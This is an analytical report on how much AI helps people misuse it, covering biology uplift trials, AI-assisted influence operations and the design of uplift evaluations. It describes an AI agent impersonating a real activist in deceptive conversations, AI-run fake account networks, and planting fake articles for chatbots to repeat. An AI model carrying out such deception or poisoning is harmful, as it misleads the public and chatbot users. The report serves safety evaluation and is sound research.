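For its September 2026 card, Anthropic asked specialists to develop dangerous scenarios with an unrestricted version of Mythos 5.1 and rate its help from 0 to 4. The median score from biologists was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in neighbouring fields. No expert has yet rated any of Anthropic's models as equal to a world-leading specialist. These ratings are experts' impressions of a speed-up rather than measurements of how much more they achieved.

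Anthropic also reports an exercise in which five teams had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Each team paired a PhD biologist with a specialist in using AI. The biologists were plant disease experts on two teams and general microbiologists on the other three. The expert teams scored slightly higher, but graders couldn't reliably tell which plans came from the expert teams, and the best of the other three teams beat one expert team on every measure.

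Five teams are far too few to establish much, and no team worked without AI. But the result fits the idea that AI first helps people who are just below a threshold, since a microbiologist already has most of a plant disease expert's training. Anthropic also gave some of its fellows, who had scientific backgrounds, a task and instructions similar to the specialists'. Their plans were only marginally feasible, and they said they had to rely on their own expertise to ask useful questions. Across all these exercises, people who knew how to challenge the model caught more of its errors, while others carried the errors into their plans.

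The latest card, for Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, describes a larger exercise of this type. According to extracts in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), 13 of 16 participants in one scenario and 14 of 16 in another said they could not have completed the task in 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for work done with Opus 5.5.

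If the estimate is right, doing 15 days of work in 16 hours would be a speed-up of more than seven times. But nobody did the work without AI to check it, and people can badly misjudge how much time AI saves. The speed-up is also less impressive because no plan scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the highest-rated plan came from a team of specialists.

OpenAI's latest system card includes a test closer to the situation of an unskilled attacker. Two leading experts in pandemic science gave an unrestricted model short, open-ended requests, as someone without specialised knowledge might, and concluded that it struggled to combine known ideas into new threats (quoted in Turner, 2026, *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*). This suggests that a beginner who doesn't know what to look for will not get a new idea for an attack just by asking. The finding doesn't apply to beginners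 who want help with a known threat, which requires no new ideas.

Anthropic's judgements go further than the published experiments. In June 2026, it wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". It also assumes that its recent models can help people with a basic technical education make known weapons, though it calls this assumption conservative and says it is hard to be sure. A company can sensibly add safeguards before it has proof, so adding them is not in itself evidence that a novice would succeed.

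There is some evidence that AI can improve laboratory work itself. OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) reports that GPT-5 found changes that made a common laboratory procedure 79 times as efficient. This helps someone who can already do the procedure. But a gain in one procedure is a poor guide to how much faster a whole project would go, because other steps may take most of the time.

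A trial with experts would be harder to run than one with novices. Expert teams are difficult to recruit, success is hard to define when the research is new, and dangerous subjects need closer oversight, according to a METR post (2026) by one of the Active Site trial's authors. The author wants researchers to start piloting expert trials now. Until they do, the public evidence will be strongest for complete beginners, who may be the people AI helps least in a laboratory.

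Reports of actual misuse also involve trained people. In September 2026, Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons (Gounder, *Anthropic report*, 2026). *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the company blocked them. The same research can have peaceful uses, so these cases do not establish that anyone was building a weapon. They may also be unrepresentative, because a scientist's detailed technical questions are more likely to attract attention than a beginner's vague ones.

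### A correct prediction with a doubtful explanation

With the models of mid-2025, AI helped beginners much more with written questions than with laboratory work, as the task models had predicted. Their explanation, that beginners lack practical skill, was only partly right, because bad advice from AI was also a large part of the problem. AI now gives better advice, so a repeat of the trial with the models of late 2026 would probably find a larger gain. If beginners with AI completed the work several times as often as those without it, that would refute the prediction. The reanalysis gives some reason to doubt that they would, since correct planning might only have doubled the number who finished.

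That limit applies to people who do the work by hand. Developers and evaluators have begun testing whether AI can run laboratory equipment. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 card describes a simulation in which the model had to do several weeks of laboratory work, including handling samples and recovering from mistakes, without human direction. If AI could do this reliably in a real automated laboratory, a beginner would no longer need the manual skills, and access to such a laboratory would become the main obstacle.

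The models also predicted that people with some laboratory training would gain more from AI at the bench than beginners would. Nobody has tested this properly. In the Active Site trial, participants with more experience of biology did not benefit detectably more when growing cells, but no participant had much experience. The system cards and LabBench suggest that trained people are better at asking for help and noticing mistakes. This is a good reason to expect the prediction to hold, but these sources do not show anyone completing more experiments.

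## Influence operations: writing became cheap, reaching people did not

Someone running an influence operation has to produce content, run the accounts or websites that publish it, get it in front of real people, and change what those people think. It may therefore not be the easiest of the four kinds of misuse for an unskilled person to take up, even though it needs no laboratory and most of the visible work is writing, which language models do well.

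Before AI, producing content in the operator's own language took little skill, since most adults can write an angry comment about a politician. Sounding like a local in a foreign country was much harder, as was writing a long article that an editor would accept. Running hundreds of fake accounts was mostly tedious, although keeping them online took some expertise. Changing people's political views was hard even for professionals.

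Reaching people was hard too. A following can take years to build. The entry rule describes this obstacle poorly because an audience is an asset an operator owns, not a skill. Even large operations lacked an audience. Meta called Doppelganger, which used fake news sites, the largest and most persistent covert Russian campaign it had seen since 2017. But according to CyberScoop, Meta's analysts saw few real users spreading the sites' material on its platforms.

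### More articles in more languages

In December 2023, the BBC and Clemson University exposed the website DCWeekly.org as part of a Russian-backed propaganda network. The site's operators had started using AI, and *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) compares its articles from before and after the change. The study covered nearly 23,000 articles and found that output had doubled, according to ScienceBlog's *AI Supercharges Russian Propaganda Machine Without Losing Its Punch*. *Russian propaganda campaign used AI to scale output without sacrificing credibility* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the articles remained as persuasive and credible as before.

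This sped up the work of people who already ran a propaganda site. A before-and-after comparison of one site can't rule out other causes, such as extra staff, and the number of articles doesn't show how many people read them. But the finding about quality fits earlier research. *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and colleagues, 2024) compared real foreign propaganda with text by GPT-3, a model older than ChatGPT, and found that GPT-3 could write highly persuasive articles.

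AI has probably lowered the skill threshold most for writing in foreign languages. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes "Stop News", an operation that a Russian marketing company apparently ran. Its staff used ChatGPT to turn Russian texts into French video scripts. A caption in one finished video had a grammatical mistake that was not in ChatGPT's translation. Probably nobody who knew French had checked the video, so people who could not write the language were evidently publishing in it.

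Another Russian operation left a Russian word in an article written without this help. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), the operation promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts in Israel. The operators used ChatGPT for social media posts but not for the articles on the institute's website, one of which called Germany's "traffic-light coalition" the "Svetofor coalition", after the Russian word for a traffic light.

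### Persuading people who are already listening

AI is also good at changing minds in conversation. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments that tested 19 language models on 707 political issues, with 76,977 participants. Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions up to 27%. Tailoring the arguments to each person or using a larger model mattered less.

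These percentages are relative. If an ordinary model moved someone's opinion by 10 points on a 100-point scale, a 51% improvement would make the shift about 15 points. Anyone can copy a set of instructions, but training a model takes technical skill, so experienced groups may benefit more than beginners.

The researchers also checked 466,769 of the models' factual claims. The models persuaded people largely by producing a lot of relevant information quickly, but the methods that made them more persuasive also made them less accurate. That tradeoff is a problem for an honest campaigner but not for a propagandist who is willing to lie, at least until someone checks the claims.

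*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with ordinary people, winners of a persuasion tournament, and elite debaters, including four world champions. AI was more persuasive than the experts. An unskilled person who has an AI write their messages could therefore be better at this step than almost any human.

However, the people in these experiments had agreed to talk. Suppose one stranger in 200 answers an unsolicited political message, and one conversation in ten changes a mind. Messaging 10,000 people would then get 50 replies and change five minds. A model twice as persuasive would change ten minds, but it would still get only 50 replies.

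One operation got around this by having an AI agent impersonate a real activist and hold live conversations with the activist's contacts, who apparently did not know. Anthropic linked the operation to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition group. At least four of the people involved worked for the group's official media, so they were not beginners.

### Who actually saw the posts

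Companies that expose influence operations often judge an operation's reach on the Breakout Scale, which the Brookings Institution published and which runs from 1 to 6. In Category 1, content stays on one platform and doesn't spread beyond the operation's own activity. In Category 2, it appears on several platforms but still doesn't spread significantly to real communities. In Category 3, some real communities pick it up, and in Category 4, it gets into mainstream media. Categories 5 and 6 cover even wider effects.

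Anthropic's September 2026 report describes nine influence operations and rates eight of them: one in Category 1, three in Category 2, three in Category 3 and one in Category 4. Most of the content drew little or no engagement from real people. The table compares some of these operations with two that OpenAI exposed.

| Operation | Output | Audience | Category | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
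| One person in Kenya | Political tweets in batches of 50 | None found outside the network that posted them | 1 | Anthropic |
| French advertising agency | At least 8,913 articles on about 70 fake news sites | Little visible engagement | 2 | Anthropic |
| "Stop News" | Articles, posts and videos with an AI newsreader | About 255,000 views for 50 YouTube videos, with no sign of wider sharing | 2 | OpenAI |
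| One person in Bangladesh | At least 300 false stories and 1,500 headlines | Videos on several channels, with no evidence of an audience beyond them | 3 | Anthropic |
| International Burke Institute | Posts promoting the institute, and a group of Telegram channels | Few views for most posts, but 10,000 to 20,000 followers for a typical Telegram channel | Low 3 | OpenAI |
| Russian operator in the Central African Republic | Scripts and news for a radio station | Listeners to daily FM broadcasts | 4 | Anthropic |

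OpenAI and Anthropic don't seem to apply the scale in quite the same way, so the ratings are only a rough guide. By OpenAI's definition, the Bangladeshi operation would probably be in Category 2, since Anthropic found its videos on several platforms but no wider audience.

A batch of tweets provides better evidence about what determines reach. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes an operation linked to Rybar, a pro-Russian media network. A single prompt produced seven tweets, and investigators found six of them on different X accounts. One got more than 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, while another got 57 views on an account with 827 followers. The tweets were worded differently, but wording alone probably doesn't explain a 2,600-fold difference in views.

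Posting more could still help, as repeated attempts at a crime do, if each post has a small chance of becoming popular by luck. The French agency's sites are some evidence against this. If each of their 8,913 articles had independently had a one in 3,000 chance of becoming popular, there would have been about a 95% chance of at least one success. This evidence is limited, however, because articles on the same obscure sites probably fail together and Anthropic banned the account early.

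Extra labour doesn't seem to solve the problem of reaching people either. The OpenAI report that covers Rybar also describes a covert Chinese law enforcement effort with at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. In a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister, none of the YouTube videos that investigators found had more than four views. This suggests that one person using AI to write as much as hundreds of people may not find an audience either.

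Some of the same Chinese effort was meant to harass dissidents, so the abuse only had to reach its targets, not a wider audience. The difficulty of reaching a large audience therefore offers little protection against harassment, and someone with no followers could do a lot more of it with AI.

### Borrowing an audience

The operations that reached the most people usually used someone else's outlet. In Anthropic's cases, the widest real reach came from state media, including radio and global television. The Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, founded the station in the Central African Republic in 2017, and AI helped its operators fill airtime they already had.

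Operators without their own outlet can try to publish in independent ones. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that an Iranian operation invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles with about a dozen publications. The operators used ChatGPT to improve the articles and prepare pitches to editors. The social media comments they generated attracted little attention, but one of the publications had nearly 2 million Facebook followers.

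In this case writing was closer to being the bottleneck, because an editor has to accept an article before anyone can read it. A fluent article under a false name can therefore reach an audience that a thousand fluent tweets would not. This is the best evidence that AI could give newcomers some reach, although nobody knows how many people read the articles or how experienced the operators were. OpenAI found something similar in Africa, where news sites published long articles under the name "Dr Manuel Godsin", who does not seem to exist.

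Operation Overload, a pro-Russian campaign, seeks attention by emailing examples of its own fakes to hundreds of media and fact-checking organisations and asking them to investigate, according to Reader Supported News' *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools*. AI has made the fakes easier to produce, but the campaign still depends on others to spread them.

The furthest-reaching operation that OpenAI has disrupted relied heavily on people. Russian operators ran a supposed research centre in Latin America whose local employees apparently did not know whom they worked for. OpenAI put it in Category 5, its first case at that level, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The operators mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to a superior, and employees seem to have written much of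 the centre's published research themselves.

AI did play some part in this operation's success. Antoniuk reports that the operators also used ChatGPT to make fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, some of which circulated online. Some of the operation's false claims spread widely enough that officials denied them. But OpenAI said that both the Russian and the Iranian campaigns "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age".

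### Fake crowds, chatbots and firms for hire

An operator could also try to build an audience, rather than borrow one, with a large network of AI-run accounts. *AI agents created thousands of fake accounts* (2026) summarises a New York Times report that groups linked to Iran, China and Israel had used agents to create accounts, post and coordinate with little human input. Agents remove much of the tedious work, but a thousand accounts with five real followers each can directly reach at most 5,000 people.

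A network can reach more people by replying to strangers. In one operation that misused Claude, more than 100 personas interacted with thousands of real accounts on Facebook and X, according to Candid.Technology's *Anthropic’s Claude AI exploited to for hundreds of fake political personas*. Fake likes and comments might also cause a platform to recommend a post to real users. If that worked reliably, a newcomer could use software to build an audience, which would count against the prediction.

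The networks exposed so far have mostly faked popularity. Anthropic found that a Turkish company had used Claude to build a platform with about 1,000 fake accounts to influence Malaysian politics. The platform's dashboards recorded millions of views, which Anthropic could not verify, and someone had asked it for a million artificial views on the prime minister's account. Anthropic rated the operation Category 2.

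Operators could also plant material for chatbots to repeat. If a chatbot searches the web and relies on a fake news site, the site's claims reach readers even if it has no followers, and the chatbot's reputation makes them more believable. Writing would then matter much more, especially on obscure subjects with few other sources. The French agency designed its articles to rank well in search engines, but low engagement on its sites is weak evidence about whether this route works, because someone who reads a claim in a chatbot's answer may never visit the site it came from. The operations described here don't show how often chatbots repeat planted claims, so this is the least tested of the possible exceptions.

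Clients with no skill at all can hire commercial firms to run operations for them. As with malware, they could do this before AI, so AI mainly changes who can sell these services and at what price. An investigator at Alethea, a firm that detects disinformation, said generative AI had lowered the cost of entry enough for many more firms to offer them (Axios, *Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era*, 2025). The Kenyan operator used the same method to promote shops and politicians, which suggests that an ordinary marketer can move into political work fairly easily.

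The clients may not get what they pay for. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a campaign against American data centres. Its operators probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. Most of the posts got little or no engagement, but a company can still make money from such campaigns if its clients cannot tell real views from fake ones. AI may therefore increase the number of firms in the business even if their campaigns persuade hardly anyone.

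### Operations that nobody has exposed

The biggest weakness in this evidence is that investigators can only rate the operations they find. Suppose 100 operations are running and ten reach large audiences. If investigators expose half of the 90 failures but only one of the ten successes, they will publish 46 cases, and only about 2% of those will be successes. The true success rate would be 10%, about five times as high.

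AI companies' reports have other biases. Anthropic often detects operations before they launch, and some of these might have found an audience if the company had not intervened. It also cannot see what happens once an operation goes live. AI companies cannot see what people do with models run on their own computers, and the Chinese law enforcement effort apparently used such models. The companies also have a commercial reason to conclude that their products gave propagandists little help.

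Popular falsehoods attract journalists and fact-checkers, which creates a bias in the other direction. But a fact-checker can debunk a claim without discovering who started it, so a successful operation may remain hidden even when its content is well known. Investigators can also overestimate reach. OpenAI first put "Stop News" in Category 3 because it seemed to have partnerships with British websites, then lowered it to Category 2 after other researchers found that the partnerships were probably fictional.

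The comparison of tweets from a single prompt is less prone to these biases, because all the tweets came from the same exposed operation. It supports the claim that an existing following matters more than AI-written text, but it can't show how many unknown operators have succeeded without a following. Platforms could get a better estimate by investigating a random sample of popular political accounts, instead of starting from tips and suspicious behaviour.

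### New operators without new audiences

The task models predicted many more posts without a matching increase in audience. There is good evidence that output has increased, and people can now publish in languages they don't know. The lone operators in Kenya and Bangladesh are the closest thing to a test of what newcomers can do. Each produced a lot of material, but neither is known to have reached a large audience.

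The prediction has therefore held among the operations we know about, but we can have moderate confidence at best that it holds for the rest. DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, similarly accepts that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns but considers their effect on public opinion an open question. The prediction is most likely to fail where an operator doesn't need a following to reach people and can instead get articles past editors or into chatbots' answers, or start private conversations. Good writing can bring an audience in those cases, and almost anyone can now produce it with AI.

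## What this means for uplift evaluations

Leading AI developers publish frameworks that set capability thresholds, the model abilities that would lead them to add stronger safeguards. Most of these thresholds concern what the model would let a particular kind of person do, so a developer needs evidence about that kind of person. For example, a trial with novices cannot show whether a model has reached a threshold about experts.

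### Whose ability the thresholds concern

The table compares the main misuse thresholds in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

| Threshold | Whose ability | What AI would make possible |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known chemical and biological weapons | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Making or obtaining a weapon that could do catastrophic damage, and using it |
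| Anthropic, new chemical and biological weapons | A well-funded team that includes recent PhDs | Work that would otherwise need one of a few hundred world-leading specialists |
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry, "High" | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Creating a known threat |
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry, "Critical" | An expert, or the AI alone | Creating a highly dangerous new threat, or doing all the work without people |
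| OpenAI, cybersecurity, "High" | Nobody in particular | Removing the bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks |
| OpenAI, cybersecurity, "Critical" | The AI alone | Attacking well-defended systems without human help |
| Google, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | People or groups with low to medium resources | Additional expected harm on a severe scale |
| Google, cybersecurity | Nobody in particular | Additional expected harm on a severe scale |

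Anthropic's threshold for known weapons and OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology are both about deskilling. So is Anthropic's threshold for new weapons, but near the top of the skill range. If AI can replace the specialist, someone with a recent PhD could do work that otherwise takes a world-leading expert. OpenAI's "High" threshold for cybersecurity is more about speed-up, because a model could reach it by letting skilled attackers run many more attacks.

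Google's threshold is about resources rather than skill. A rich group with no scientists may be well resourced, and a virologist working alone is not, so a trial that recruits people by their training would test the threshold imperfectly.

Developers also change which actors they worry about. According to the change log for Anthropic's policy (Anthropic, 2026), a March 2025 version added a threshold about state programmes with moderate resources. Anthropic revised its threshold for new weapons in May 2026, and the current wording describes a team with millions of dollars but doesn't mention a state. Researchers who designed a study around the older wording might have recruited the wrong people.

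None of the thresholds specifies how many people AI would have to help. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, points out that the "High" threshold for biology could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. If ten million people have the relevant background, 0.01% of them is still 1,000 people.

Thresholds about the AI alone are easier to test because researchers don't need volunteers. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached the "Critical" level. It based this judgment on expert assessments and a few days of internal tests.

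### Separating new entrants from faster experts

Researchers who want to tell deskilling from a speed-up need at least four groups: novices and experts, each with and without AI. They should also test the AI alone on the same tasks, as Vaccaro and colleagues recommend.

The invented results below show why evaluations have to report results for novices and experts separately. Researchers test two AI tools on equal numbers of each and record how many complete an activity.

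| | No AI | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 4% | 34% | 4% |
| Experts | 56% | 56% | 86% |
| Average of the two groups | 30% | 45% | 45% |
| AI alone | – | 33% | 0% |

Both tools raise the average from 30% to 45%, but Tool A helps only novices and Tool B helps only experts. Suppose a million novices and a thousand experts would attempt the activity in real life. Tool A would lead to 300,000 more successes and Tool B to 300.

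Completion rates can also miss a speed-up. An expert counts as one success whether a project takes two days or ten. Researchers should give experts a fixed period and count how many projects they finish, or measure the time and quality of each one.

The result for the AI alone helps to explain the novices' gains. Tool A does almost as well alone as it does with a novice, so the novice's own ability hardly matters. Vaccaro and colleagues measure this with a second ratio,

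$$S = \frac{\text{HAI}}{\max(\text{H}, \text{AI})}$$

which is above 1 only if people with AI do better than both people alone and AI alone. For novices using Tool A, uplift is 34/4, or 8.5, but $S$ is 34/33, or about 1.03. In the computer-based biology study, $S$ would often have been below 1, because the AI did better alone than with novices.

An AI cannot do bench work alone unless it controls laboratory equipment. Researchers could instead have a skilled technician follow its instructions exactly. If the technician failed too, the advice was probably bad, but if the technician succeeded where novices had failed, the novices probably lacked manual skill. After the Active Site trial, Rodriguez and colleagues had to work out why novices had failed from conversations and notebooks.

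If AI first enables people who could already almost do a harmful task, a study that compares only beginners with specialists could miss them. Including people from a neighbouring field would help, such as microbiologists attempting a virologist's task.

### What the comparison group should have

The companies measure AI's effect against different baselines. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology assumes unlimited access to the tools of 2021. Google compares its models with a world without generative AI, and Anthropic's threshold for new weapons assumes access to the best AI models of 2023.

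The choice of baseline can greatly change the measured uplift. Suppose that 5% of novices can complete a task with the tools of 2021, 10% with AI models already on the market, and 12% with a new model. The new model's uplift is 2.4 compared with the 2021 tools and 1.2 compared with existing models. The first ratio measures how far AI as a whole has opened the task to novices, and the second measures how much this release would add. Google considers that added effect when deciding whether to release a model, reasoning that a release adds less risk if similar models with weak safeguards are already available.

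A developer needs both figures. If ten successive releases each raised novices' success by a factor of 1.2 compared with what was already on the market, no single release would look alarming, but together they would raise it about sixfold.

The comparison group should also have access to whatever offenders can already buy. In a study of network intrusion, researchers could give every participant a budget to spend on harmless stand-ins for the tools on sale. Otherwise the researchers would credit AI with removing steps that offenders could already skip.

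Comparing AI with the internet alone is also becoming harder, because search engines now show AI-written answers. Researchers have to block these or accept that the comparison group is using some AI.

### Single steps, whole activities and practice

End-to-end success is closest to what matters for harm, but a study that measures only that cannot show where people got stuck. Measuring individual steps helps show where, and can also make a study cheaper. If only 5% of novices with AI can do the suspected bottleneck step, researchers know that at most 5% can complete the whole activity without having to test the other steps.

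The argument doesn't work in reverse. If 80% of novices can do the suspected bottleneck, some other step may still stop most of them.

Researchers should give participants who fail a step the correct materials to start the next one. Otherwise hardly anyone reaches the last steps, and researchers learn little about them. But some participants should attempt the whole activity without this help, because a small mistake that looks harmless at one step can ruin the next.

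Reports should give both the ratio and the difference, since two results with the same ratio can add very different numbers of successes.

The amount of practice participants get with AI could also change the result, since many volunteers in the Active Site trial never showed the AI a photograph of their work. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend deliberately varying such conditions, including how well people know the model and what software they use with it. Researchers could randomly assign half of the AI group to a course on using AI and give the comparison group equal practice with search tools. The untrained half would show what a casual user can do, and the trained half would be closer to a determined offender with months to practise.

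Researchers also have to decide whether to test what the model can do, with safety filters off, or what the public product will do, with them on. The AI Security Institute's fraud evaluation combined the two, so its low scores could reflect either inability or refusal.

### How many people a trial needs

Trials with few participants often miss real effects, especially when success is rare. The usual approximate formula for the number of people in each group is

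$$n = \frac{z^2 \, [\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_2 - p_1)^2}$$

where $p_1$ is the completion rate without AI and $p_2$ is the rate with AI. The value of $z^2$ depends on how often the researchers are willing to be wrong. If they accept a 5% risk of a false alarm, it is about 7.85 for an 80% chance of detecting a real effect and about 13 for a 95% chance. This chance of detection is called statistical power.

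If AI doubles the completion rate from 6% to 12%, a trial needs about 350 people per group to have 80% power to detect the increase (7.85 × (0.056 + 0.106) / 0.0036). The Active Site trial, the largest of its kind in biology, had about 77 per group. The table gives the group sizes needed for other increases.

| Completion without and with AI | Ratio | People per group, 80% power | People per group, 95% power |
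|---|---|---|---|
| 6% and 12% | 2 | 350 | 580 |
| 6% and 21% | 3.5 | 78 | 130 |
| 6% and 30% | 5 | 36 | 60 |
| 1% and 5% | 5 | 280 | 470 |
| 1% and 2% | 2 | 2,300 | 3,800 |

The trial was therefore about the right size to detect an increase of 15 percentage points, but far too small to detect a doubling reliably.

Vaccaro and colleagues recommend 95% power, because overlooking a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm. They suggest planning for the smallest effect that would be a safety concern, and give an uplift of 5 as an example. The required study size also depends on how many people succeed without AI. In the table, detecting a fivefold increase takes 60 people per group if 6% succeed without AI, and 470 if 1% do.

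A statistically insignificant result is not evidence of safety either. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend equivalence testing, in which researchers decide in advance how large an increase they would tolerate and claim safety only if the data rule out anything larger. In the Active Site trial, the upper limit of the uncertainty interval for the core sequence's pooled estimate was 2.35. Researchers could use this to argue against a fivefold increase but not a doubling.

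Trials are too small to rule out very rare successes. If nobody in a group of $n$ people succeeds, the true rate could still be as high as about $3/n$ (with 95% confidence), which is 3% for a group of 100. To show that a model enables fewer than 0.01% of novices, researchers would need about 30,000 volunteers, none of whom succeeded. If OpenAI's threshold meant 0.01%, no realistic trial could show that a model was below it.

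Trials with experts can be smaller, which helps because experts are hard to recruit. These trials can measure time and quality, which vary continuously and so give more information than success or failure. About 63 people per group are enough for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation. Each expert can also do some projects with AI and similar ones without it, in random order, which further reduces the number of experts needed. This works less well with novices, because what they learn on one project helps them with the next.

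### What the largest biology trial required

The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million. In a post for METR, one of its authors estimates that the Virology Capabilities Test cost $0.4 million to develop and that LAB-Bench, another set of biology questions, cost $2.9 million. Developers can reuse a benchmark on every new model, but the author says models now outscore experts on most biology benchmarks within months. After that, a benchmark can no longer show that a model is too weak to be dangerous.

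At the trial's average cost of about $12,400 per participant, a trial with 350 people in each group would cost about $8.7 million. The actual cost should be lower because most of the costs were fixed. Adding another AI model for participants to use is also straightforward.

The author considers staff a bigger obstacle than money. Four people worked full-time for more than a year to design and pilot the laboratory tasks, get ethical approval, recruit 153 people and run the trial. The author thinks later trials could be faster, but would still need excellent organisers. Somebody also has to read hundreds of pages of conversations to find where the AI gave bad advice, which turned out to matter a great deal.

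Timing was another problem, because companies launched four new frontier models during the trial and typically have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. The author therefore proposes a separate series of trials, perhaps two a year at first, to check the benchmarks that companies use between trials.

The author believes the trial was useful even though it found no significant effect on end-to-end success. Experts had disagreed widely about how many novices could do the work without AI, and the trial gave them a figure to start from. The researchers had also collected forecasts beforehand, so they could show that the result was a surprise.

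Such a trial might understate what AI can do in practice, because volunteers may be slow to learn how to use it and other developers may take months to build useful tools around a new model. The author concludes that companies should combine trials with other evidence and develop safeguards before a trial shows they are needed. Filters for dangerous biology questions probably took teams of engineers months to build, so a company that waited for the result before starting would be late. A company should also decide in advance which results would make it use its safeguards.

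### Estimating the risk step by step

Some researchers try to estimate the danger without running a trial. Murray and colleagues argue that developers' frameworks measure what models can do but not how much harm would follow. Their risk models, published in December 2025, use the factors described earlier: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes, the chance of success, and the damage.

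To estimate the chance of success, they divide an attack into steps and ask experts about each one. A typical question is how likely a criminal group would be to succeed at a step if it had an AI that could solve a certain benchmark task but nothing harder. Experts answer for about five tasks of increasing difficulty, give a range for each answer, discuss their reasons with each other and then revise. The researchers multiply the results:

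$$P(\text{success}) = \prod_{i} P(\text{step } i \mid \text{earlier steps succeeded})$$

If attackers could take several routes to the same goal, the model calculates the chance that at least one works. A computer then draws thousands of values from the experts' ranges to produce a distribution of yearly damage.

This work is also slow. For the ransomware scenario, Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts. Nine agreed, and each had to make about 50 estimates twice. The researchers found some evidence that their reviewers were paying attention. When they secretly falsified three of the 12 probabilities they sent to one reviewer, the reviewer objected to all three.

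Multiplying the success rates of the steps is consistent with the weakest-step argument. Asking experts to assume that earlier steps succeeded also avoids the error of treating the steps as independent. Suppose half of all attackers can do both steps of an attack and the other half can do neither. Each step has a 50% success rate, so multiplying the two rates gives 25%, but the true figure is 50%. An expert who assumes the first step succeeded should put the second at 100%, which gives the correct total of 50%.

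The models handle bottlenecks less well in explaining why risk has increased. The researchers divide the increase among the steps in proportion to the logarithm of each step's gain. In the earlier example, AI raised a novice's chances at four steps from 50% to 95% but left the fifth at 5%, so each of the four would account for a quarter of the increase and the fifth for none. This correctly describes what AI has changed so far, but an AI that raised the fifth step to 95% would multiply the success rate by 19, whereas perfecting any one of the others would multiply it by only 1.05. Defenders who looked only at these shares might ignore the fifth step, so they should ask how much the next improvement at each step would add.

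Sudden change is also hard for these models to represent. Clearing the last bottleneck should increase the number of attackers and their success rate together, but Murray and colleagues estimate the two separately and acknowledge that they don't model the link. They also fill in the values between the five benchmark tasks, so a jump between two tasks would look like a gradual rise.

Each scenario assumes a particular type of attacker, from hobbyists to the most capable states. A beginner who became able to carry out a gang's attack would have to be modeled as an additional gang, with a gang's chance of success. That would overstate the harm if most newcomers were only barely able to carry out the attack.

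The biggest weakness is that the estimates all depend on judgement about how benchmark scores translate into success by real people, which is what experts got wrong about the biology trial. The language models used in place of experts in most scenarios also sometimes estimated that an AI able to solve a harder task would help attackers less than one that could solve only easier tasks.

Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. A more promising use is to find the uncertain step that affects the total most and run a trial on it. They also hope to publish predictions before uplift studies begin and compare them with the results, which would show whether the method works.

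### A standard measure of uplift

Vaccaro and colleagues want developers to report uplift as routinely as they report benchmark scores. Current practice falls far short of this. Of the nine public evaluations they reviewed, four gave no sample size. Among the rest, the smallest had 15 teams and the largest had 100 people in groups of 25, and only one evaluation released its data. A study with 25 people per group would miss even an increase in completion from 6% to 30% about a third of the time.

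Under the proposal, a system card would include scores for people alone, the AI alone and people with AI, along with the uplift ratio and its uncertainty. Government AI safety institutes would review study plans before data collection began, in private because some plans could be dangerous to publish. They would also keep a secure register of results. Regulators would require a review whenever uplift exceeded a set value.

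A common format would make it much easier to compare models and would discourage companies from leaving out awkward results. But the uplift ratio is a poor choice for the main number, because some of the ratios in the review compare scores for written plans and don't measure how many more people could carry one out. Claude Opus 4's uplift of 2.5 on one such test means that plans scored 2.5 times as high with its help.

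A legal limit based on the ratio could also produce strange decisions. With a limit of 5, an increase from 0.1% to 0.5% would trigger a review, but an increase from 10% to 30% would not, even though the larger increase adds 50 times as many successes. The standard would be more useful if it also required developers to report the participants' training, the completion rates used to calculate the ratio, and separate results for novices and experts.

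Researchers also need safe tasks that predict performance on dangerous ones. Vaccaro and colleagues propose scoring tasks on features such as complexity, required knowledge and time, then checking whether uplift on one task predicts uplift on similar tasks. But their suggested standards are inconsistent. Their example in the main text is a safe task that explains at least 25% of the variation in results on similar tasks, but in the appendix they would accept a correlation of 0.25, which explains only about 6%. Because nobody can ethically run the dangerous task itself, researchers also have to assume that a relationship found among safe tasks holds for dangerous ones.

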